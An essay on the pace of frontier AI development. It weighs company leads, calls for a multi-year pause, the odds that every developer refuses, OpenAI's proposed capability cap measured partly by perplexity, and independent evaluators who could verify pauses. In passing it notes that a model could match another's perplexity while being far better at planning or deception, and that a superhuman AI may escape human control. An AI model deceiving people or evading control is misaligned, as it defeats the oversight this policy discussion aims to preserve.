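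A company with a lead has more freedom. If A is six months ahead, it can spend six weeks on safety and still finish first. Amodei has said that Anthropic probably gave up a large part of its several-month lead when it held back its Mythos model from February to June. A lead of that size allows a pause of weeks or months, but not years.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small requires a slowdown lasting many years, and that the United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China. He therefore wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then make a serious attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. If China is determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without falling behind. Amodei thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He doesn't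 want authoritarian states to build the technology first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes it can be built safely, although he says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that.

Refusing is also harder when more people have to do it. An amateur can turn down a game of chess without asking anyone, but humanity refuses to build an AI only if every developer able to build it refuses. If five developers each have an independent 90 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all five refuse is 59 percent. With ten developers, it is 35 percent. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads of the four largest AI companies endorsed a slower pace in September. This should make each of them more likely to slow down if the others do, but it doesn't bind them or anyone else.

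In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose something between refusing to build superhuman AI and building it without limits. They would limit how capable an AI may become relative to people, like capping a chess opponent's rating. The limit could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. They argue, as quoted in Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'*, that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding.

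That requires a way to measure the rating. OpenAI suggests combining other tests with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty about the next word is, on average, the same as if ten words were equally likely. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but nobody knows how closely it tracks the ability to win a conflict with people. Two models could have the same perplexity even if one was much better at planning or deception. A limit based on perplexity might therefore restrict an AI's overall strength much less than it seems to.

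OpenAI also says it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control, and that every leading developer should be willing to make the same commitment. Anthropic's withdrawn promise is a reason not to rely on such commitments alone. A pause would be more credible if outsiders could check it. Amodei wants the law to require independent evaluators with the kind of access employees have, and Anthropic has begun working with some. They could see whether a training run had stopped, which would answer part of Tech Trenches' complaint and give rival companies less reason to suspect each other. Evaluators inside American companies can't check what developers in China are doing, so a pause as long as Lifland wants would need inspections that the American and Chinese governments both accept.
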